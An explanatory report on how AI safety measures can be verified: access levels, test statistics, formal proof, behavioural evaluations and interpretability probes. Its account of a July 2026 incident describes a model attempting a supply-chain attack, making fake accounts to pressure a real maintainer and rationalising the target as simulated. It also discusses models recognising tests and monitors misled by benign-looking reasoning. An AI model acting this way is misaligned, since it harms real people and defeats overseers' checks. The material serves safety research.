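# Technical guardrails and institutional oversight for AI: what can be verified and what depends on governance

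## What does it mean to verify an AI safety measure?

AI safety measures are the steps that companies and governments take to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Engineers build some of these measures into the systems, while others are rules, inspections and institutions that bind the people who build the systems. Verifying a measure means checking a claim about it with evidence that does not rely on the word of the party making the claim. That party is usually the developer, meaning the company or state that builds or runs the AI system. The verifier might be an auditor, a regulator, a rival state or an international body.

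Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The problem is more serious between states, because a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses "verifiability" to mean the extent to which each state can determine whether the others comply, and argues that whole agreements can depend on it.

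### How developers make, guard and release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the state of the art. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. They collect and clean a vast set of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Post-training refines the model with worked examples, rewards for wanted outputs and penalties for unwanted ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and release the whole system to the public, to selected customers or only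 to their own staff. They continue to update it after release. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky the system will be in the real world.

A technical guardrail is an engineering measure meant to prevent or reveal harmful behaviour. For example, a filter checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks harmful material. A permission limit can stop an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) from accessing a payment system. A monitor tracks the agent's actions and raises an alarm if it detects a problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so developers combine several guardrails.

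Institutional oversight consists of the rules, organisations and powers that make developers disclose information, submit to checks and act on the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and that the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a qualifying model before its first release to "trusted partners". *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. Officials were already shaping releases in June. That month OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request,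 and hours later Anthropic announced that it had approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### Four questions to ask of any check

To judge a report that a safety measure has been verified, a reader needs to know exactly what is being claimed, who checked it, what they had access to, and how often that kind of check gives the wrong result.

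Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. A laboratory that counts how often a model writes working attack code is evaluating the model. It is also verifying only if it compares the count with a claim, such as a figure the developer has published. An audit usually involves both.

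Accepting a developer's figure is not verification, even when the developer formally attests to it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, once received an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of minimal disclosure. The attestation was probably useful evidence, since a false one would have harmed OpenAI if it came to light, but METR still had to take OpenAI's word for it.

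It matters who checks a safety measure because developers are also trying to ship products. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outsider escapes that pressure only if the developer cannot choose, pay or dismiss them at will.

### Presence claims, absence claims and errors

A presence claim states that a model has some property, and one good example proves it. For instance, if a model breaks into a test network once, it can break into that network. No number of examples proves an absence claim, which states that a model lacks a property.

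Even if a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, tests can miss rare failures. Suppose it fails at random on one request in 10,000. A tester who tries 10,000 requests still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, because (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 30,000 requests. At the same failure rate, a product that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 10,000 times a day. If the test requests resemble the real ones, testing can support a claim such as "fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests of this kind", but it cannot show that the failure rate is zero.

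Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, raise the harder problem that a model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had it. If the hiding is perfect, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the model has the property. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so by Bayes' rule the record should not change anyone's odds that the model has the property, however many tests it covers. Real models may hide properties badly, in which case testing provides some evidence, but how well a model hides them is also unknown.

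Aviation regulators also accept probabilistic evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation differs because engineers know comparatively well how aircraft fail and physics bounds the conditions in which they operate. Frontier AI does not yet have similarly well-understood limits. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability exists, or for bounding bias and robustness, but not as proof that a model has no hidden objective.

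A verifier can miss a dangerous ability or a broken rule (a false negative), or report one that isn't there (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues argue that more access and more time reduce both errors, since evaluators can draw out dormant abilities and rerun tests that gave a fluke result. Even then, some results remain ambiguous. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that methods based on random sampling may struggle to tell a small violation from statistical noise. The verifier then has to decide whether to ask for clarification, investigate, demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty.

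They also point out that a cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so a single high detection rate can be misleading. If a treaty's inspectors catch false reports 95% of the time but find hidden data centres only 20% of the time, the treaty's real detection rate is close to 20%.

### What the verifier may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most later work uses for access levels.

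| Access level | What the verifier sees | What that makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the verifier's choosing | Standard test sets, attacks written by hand |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise estimates, stronger attacks |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, with the right to retrain the model | Searches for dormant abilities, study of the model's internal computations |
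| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

Seth and Sankarapu put these on a single scale, with outside-the-box access just above black-box, and add a new top level, "state-embedded", whose name suggests a government with a permanent presence inside the developer. They use the scale to argue that laws already presume more access than independent verifiers can get.

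A single scale hides some gaps in access, though, because a verifier who has the weights may still not know which tests the developer ran and left out of its report. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by separately rating access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is often the scarcest of the three. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week at most.

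Developers have reason to limit auditors' access, since more access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights.

### Three approaches to verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary approaches. The names match fairly well with four routes in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*: audits by people, protection for whistleblowers, software that leaves records that are hard to falsify, and hardware that attests to what a developer did with it.

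On that reading, oversight-based verification relies on inspectors with a right to see documents and systems, or on employees who can safely report what they know. It suits claims about conduct and needs no new technology, but its reliability depends on those people's access and independence.

Proof-based verification relies on mathematics or cryptography instead of an inspector. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* gives two examples: a mathematical proof that a piece of code behaves as claimed, and cryptography that lets an outsider confirm that something happened without seeing the model's weights or data. Someone must first state the claim in exact terms, which is possible for "this program never writes outside its own folder" but not yet for "this model does not deceive its users."

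Infrastructure-based verification checks chips and data centres, which are much harder to hide or copy than data and algorithms. It is still unclear whether this could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites expert estimates for building checks into AI hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

These categories overlap. Confidential computing is a chip feature that can run an agreed test on a secret model and sign the result, so it belongs to both hardware and cryptography. Baker and colleagues report that the UK institute has already piloted it with Anthropic.

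### "This model is safe to release", in five claims

If a developer announces that its new model is safe to release, a verifier cannot check that directly, because no test gives "safe" as a result. The verifier has to split the announcement into claims about which model is being released, what it can do, what its safeguards stop, what the developer did, and what happens if a test fails.

The first claim to verify is that evaluators tested the same weights that customers will get. This can be false without any intent to deceive, because developers may keep changing a model in the weeks before release. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any weight changes, makes the claim easy to check. The verifier must either take the fingerprint at testing and again at release, or trust the machine that takes it.

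Finding out what a model can do requires testing it with the guardrails off, since a refusal can conceal an ability. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers disabled the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models and had them attack a mock company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded, which proves that they can break into such a network. Had they failed, the claim that they lacked this ability would have needed much more support, including retraining, better tools and weeks of further attempts.

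Those results do not show what the safeguards stop, as the AI Security Institute itself warns. Finding that out requires attackers to test the finished system with every guardrail on, and the verifier also wants the filters' error figures. Black-box access is a handicap here because it does not let anyone study the filters separately from the model. A checkable claim might be that skilled attackers with 200 hours succeed in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. That claim would not stay true for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

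Verifying what the developer did means establishing which data went into training, which tests staff ran and whether they reported the bad results. A verifier can learn very little of this from the model's outputs. The evidence is in training records, logs of chip use, internal documents and employees' memories. The developer controls most of it and could alter it to look better, so a careful verifier compares sources that would be difficult to falsify together. Brundage and colleagues define a top level of assurance at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, and they say it is not yet feasible.

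A verifier can confirm that a written rule for failed tests exists, that a named person has the power to stop a release, and that earlier failures led to a halt, but none of this guarantees that the next failure will. Verification produces a finding that somebody else must act on. In nuclear arms control, as Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, then refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

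### Where the line falls

The five claims, like most safety measures, combine parts that can be verified with parts that depend on governance, whether the measure is technical or institutional. A filter is technical, and a verifier can count the attacks that get past it, but someone has to decide whether one in a thousand is few enough and which subjects the filter should block. An audit is institutional, but a verifier can check whether the auditors had the model's weights, how long they had them, and whether the developer fixed the problems they found. With a cap on training compute (the processing that AI chips do), a verifier can confirm that a model stayed under the limit without learning whether the limit serves its purpose.

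Some parts of Executive Order 14409 are also easier to verify than others. Anyone with the records could confirm that an agency had a model for 30 days. The threshold for covering a model is harder to check because it is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency both sets it and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

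Access to a model for testing can be a political question. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had reviewed them. The reason given was that the developers are American companies, not that the institute's tests were poor.

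## What can tests and proofs establish about a model and its guardrails?

How much anyone can verify about a guardrail depends on how engineers built it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices and wants to be sure that the agent never pays one without a person's approval. Its engineers could put a short piece of ordinary code between the agent and the bank to reject every unapproved payment. They could also train the model to decline such payments, or have a second model read each proposed action and block suspicious ones. Any of these might work well in practice, but only the first contains an explicit rule that a verifier can read.

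### Rules in code and learned behaviour

The code between the agent and the bank is a permission limit. It runs the same check on every payment, whatever the agent's reasoning. A verifier can read the check, look for other routes to the bank, and sometimes prove that no input lets an unapproved payment through. But the limit covers only the actions its author thought to restrict, so an agent that cannot pay an invoice may still be able to delete it.

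A trained refusal has no equivalent lines of code. The developer adjusts the model's weights until it usually declines a certain kind of request, and the resulting tendency lies somewhere among billions of weights that also produce the rest of the model's behavior. A learned filter is a separate model that scores each request or answer, and the system blocks whatever scores above a threshold. A verifier can look up the threshold, but nobody can yet tell from the filter's weights which texts will score above it, so the verifier has to try examples and count the mistakes.

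Those counts can mislead when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter stops 99 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests are harmful. The developer can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but then more harmful ones get through. A verifier therefore needs both error rates at the threshold the developer actually uses.

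### What formal proof covers

In formal verification, engineers state in mathematical language what a program must do, then use a proof checker to confirm that it does so for every possible input. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this in *seL4* for the core of an operating system, the part that keeps programs from interfering with one another. The core had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, worked correctly.

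Permission limits are well suited to proof because their rules are short and exact. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon developed for writing such rules. The researchers proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. They then compared the production code with the model on huge numbers of random inputs, which can reveal errors in the code but does not prove it correct.

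Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 internal nodes and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. With so few inputs, the researchers could state exactly what the network should do if the other aircraft was distant and slow. A frontier model has billions of weights and accepts any text, and nobody has defined "harmful advice" mathematically. As of late 2026, formal proof covers some of the software around such models but not their behaviour in the open world.

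Advocates think this boundary can move a long way. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that AI will take over the slow work of writing proofs. People would not need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a small, simple program can check it. This makes proofs attractive for verification between parties who distrust each other. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what a guarantee would need: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model.

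Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof gives certainty about symbols, not about the physical world. Proving that an AI system's output will never help cause an epidemic would require a far more detailed model of biology and human behaviour than any that exists, along with accurate data about the starting conditions. Making proofs easier to produce would not supply that model or data. The objection is much weaker for the payment rule, which concerns only the state of a few computer systems and can be specified in a sentence. Proofs therefore seem most useful for limiting what an agent can access and least useful for showing that it will use that access well.

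### How a behavioural evaluation works

Verifiers mostly rely on behavioural evaluations to check what proofs do not cover. These evaluations judge a model by what it outputs or does. The evaluators choose a behaviour, write tasks that give the model a chance to show it, and decide which tools the model gets and which guardrails stay on. They run each task several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and then grade the results.

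Some abilities are easy to grade. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model tries to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network, and a program can check whether it succeeded. It is harder to grade whether an agent exceeded its instructions or misled someone. A person or another model has to read the record and decide, so the grader's mistakes affect the result.

An evaluation proves that a model did something under the test conditions, which is enough to support a claim that the model can do it. But most safety claims are about how rarely something happens, and evaluators need statistics to support those.

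### What a clean record is worth

If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^3,000 chance of passing every trial, and this chance is below 5% when p is above about 0.1%. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures in ten million similar uses. To show that the rate is low enough for no more than ten failures, the evaluators would need about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions with automatic grading, but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

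The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that real use resembles the test, and both assumptions often fail. If the 3,000 trials are really 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. Customers may write in languages that the evaluators did not try, and an attacker keeps searching until something fails rather than picking requests at random.

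Tests are a worse guide to real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. A clean record is worthless as evidence if a dangerous model would always hide its behaviour during tests, and it can be almost worthless if the model would only probably do so. Suppose a verifier starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, which would show up in one request in a thousand if the model behaved naturally. After 3,000 clean trials, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to about 0.5%. But if there is a 90% chance that such a model would recognise the whole set of tests and behave well throughout, the same record lowers it only to 9.1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would leave it there, so disguising the tests better would help much more than adding to them.

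### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a capture-the-flag exercise, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff had run the exercise 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

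Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

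During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was a reasonable mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically summarises the model's work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's commands. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

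With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful, but even with all 16 it continued to prepare or carry out the attack in every run. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Instead of putting such an order in a summary, operators would normally put it in the instructions at the start of a task, and it might work better there.

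Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Even so, a verifier who interviews a model about its limits, or grades it on written ethical dilemmas, may not learn how it will act 50 steps into a difficult task.

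Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes treated the date being 2026 as a sign of a simulation. All these errors favoured continuing the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they lacked the training records to check.

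This matters for guardrails because many monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look harmless. A block on internet access does not depend on the model's reasoning. Anthropic notes that the institute no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests. An inspector can check this permission limit without determining why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

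### When models recognise the test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built a larger evaluation of 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts on it, then measured how far the model went towards attacking an outsider. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models tested, also simulated the environment and classified the results, so any systematic error in its judgement affects every row below, including its own.

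| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The high figures show that the July attack was not an isolated case. The zeros are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 1% on its attempt rate, or about 3% if the three runs of each scenario are similar enough to count as one. This result does not distinguish it from Mythos 5.1, which made one attempt. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but possibly for a different reason. When it gave up on an attack, its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas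 Opus 5.5's mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might not score zero.

Awareness of the test can bias the results in either direction. If a model believes that its surroundings are fake, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, which makes its 32% figure difficult to interpret. The test understates the danger if a model holds back because it realises that someone is checking whether it behaves. Researchers usually use "evaluation awareness" to mean this second kind.

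Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a check in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose correctly 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's newer models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether these models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. The test results alone can't show which explanation is right, but evidence from inside the model or records of how the newer models behave in ordinary use might.

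Bad behaviour still matters when the model said it was in a simulation. The people in the July incident were real. OpenAI has found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where they were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat even harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence.

UK AISI has been similarly cautious about good results. When it tested whether models would undermine safety research, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted sabotage. The institute declined to conclude that they never would, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had noticed the test. In an earlier study, it also noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's tests might not create such an opportunity.

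### Why abilities are getting harder to measure

A different problem with tests of ability is that evaluators are running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR, the non-profit that tests frontier models, summarises a model's ability as its "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the 50% point by fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's success rate.

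In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the model had nearly exhausted the task set. Few of the tasks were long enough to challenge it, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans instead of measuring it. When a model passes almost every task, evaluators can set a lower bound on its ability but learn very little about its upper limit.

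In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to tasks like these, so each score depends on human graders, who are slow and may disagree.

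Adding long tasks to a benchmark is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of inventing the tasks.

Outside analysts have found that METR's trend is more robust than its individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks to the calculation. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues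 that benchmark horizons exaggerate what models achieve at work. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale can represent different amounts of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

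Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports Naam's conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores. These results are a good reason to doubt that a model with a high score will work reliably, but they are less reassuring about safety. A business needs a model to succeed nearly every time, while someone misusing it may need only one success in twenty attempts. A benchmark can therefore overstate how useful a model is to a business without showing the most it could do for someone misusing it.

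### Where tests are enough

Testing is still the right tool for many claims. For example, an auditor of a model that helps screen job applications can submit 10,000 matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex and compare the acceptance rates. If the model accepts about 30% of each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points at most. The auditor can then say that any gap in applications of this kind is small, and another auditor can repeat the check. Tests of robustness, such as checking whether spelling mistakes change a model's answers, work the same way.

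Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests mostly for claims about properties that break down into measurable parts, where an error would have moderate consequences. They call an assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from the result to the claim, though the claim may still be true in either case.

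By that standard, it is sound to claim that Opus 5.5 made no attempt to attack an outsider in 300 runs of these 100 scenarios, because another laboratory with the scenarios and the model could check this. The broader claim that Opus 5.5 does not attack outsiders is fragile because it relies on the model not having recognised the test, and the evaluators suspect that it sometimes did.

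## Can interpretability show that a model has no hidden aims?

Opus 5.5's clean record would be much better evidence if someone could look inside the model and see whether it had recognised the tests. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour, are trying to make that possible. Many hope to detect hidden aims, which are goals that a model acts on but does not disclose when asked. As of late 2026, their tools sometimes find an aim that other researchers have planted in a model. The tools can't show that a model has no hidden aims, partly because the person using them often has to guess what to look for.

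### How the tools work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands, called activations. Anyone who can run the weights can record the activations exactly, but they are hard to interpret because a single number rarely stands for a single concept. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of the numbers that tend to rise together when a concept is present.

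A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build a lie detector, researchers collect many honest and dishonest answers, run the model on each, and record the activations h at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

σ(w·h + b)

comes out close to 1 for dishonest answers and close to 0 for honest ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe costs very little to run afterwards, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

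Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained more elaborate probes on 163,016 transcripts. To avoid arguing about intent, they looked only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. In their training examples, the transcript or common knowledge settles what the model should believe. For instance, a search result may have just contradicted the answer. The researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

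A probe finds only the property its builders chose. A sparse autoencoder starts without such a choice. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each f is the strength of one dictionary entry, and nearly all of them are zero. Training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty on the total strength, which keeps the number of nonzero terms small. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each entry and guesses a label for it, such as "criticism of governments". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several known faults of the method, including duplicate entries and dictionaries that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. These changes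 make verification harder, because a second laboratory may not find the entry on which the first based its conclusion.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Researchers take pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtract the average activations for one group from those for the other. They add the resulting vector v to the model's activations h at a chosen strength α, giving h + αv. If a model steered towards honesty produces a confession, the auditor has a lead, but it may be false. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that models steered in this way often produced confessions to faults they did not have.

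Activation patching tests whether some part of a model causes a behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Researchers save the activations from the France prompt, run the Poland prompt, and overwrite the activations at one layer and token with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations carried the information about the country. Repeating the swap at other layers and tokens shows where the information travels.

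Some researchers train one language model, called an oracle, to describe the activations of another. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations into blank positions in the oracle's prompt, then asked a question about them in plain English. They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which words came just before it. They then tested it on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Unlike a probe, an oracle can answer open questions, but it may sound just as confident when it is wrong.

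### What a good score means

For a probe, the basic figures are the share of deceptive answers it flags (its recall) and the share of honest answers it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). Both depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. Researchers often report a figure that does not, the AUROC:

AUROC = P(score of a random deceptive answer > score of a random honest answer)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups of examples. That information may reflect a difference in topic or style rather than deception, and the model may not use it.

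A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when the threshold is set to flag few neutral turns. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979 on the records of AI agents. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The agents were Gemini models, but the researchers replayed their records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. Such a probe can be useful for monitoring, but its results do not show what went on inside the agent.

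Causal faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for when researchers intervene on the model. There are several versions. For patching, a common one is

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

where m is some measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of answering "Paris". If this probability is 90% on the French prompt, 2% on the Polish prompt and 68% on the Polish prompt after patching, the score is 0.66/0.88, or 0.75. The patched activations were enough to restore three quarters of the effect on this pair of prompts. Other parts of the model might have done so too, and another pair might give a different result. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, cite work suggesting that several different explanations can be valid for the same behaviour. An auditor looking for hidden aims also has a more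 basic problem, because patching needs a prompt on which the behaviour appears. If nobody has found one, there is nothing to restore.

Explanation utility measures how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of what the model will do:

utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a person predicts a model's answers correctly 60% of the time unaided and 75% of the time after reading an explanation, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. A high score shows that the explanation gave the reader new information they could use, but not that the model works as described, since a wrong account can still predict well. The score also covers only the kinds of situation in the test.

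### When deception is rare

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 95%, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged answer is deceptive is

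(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

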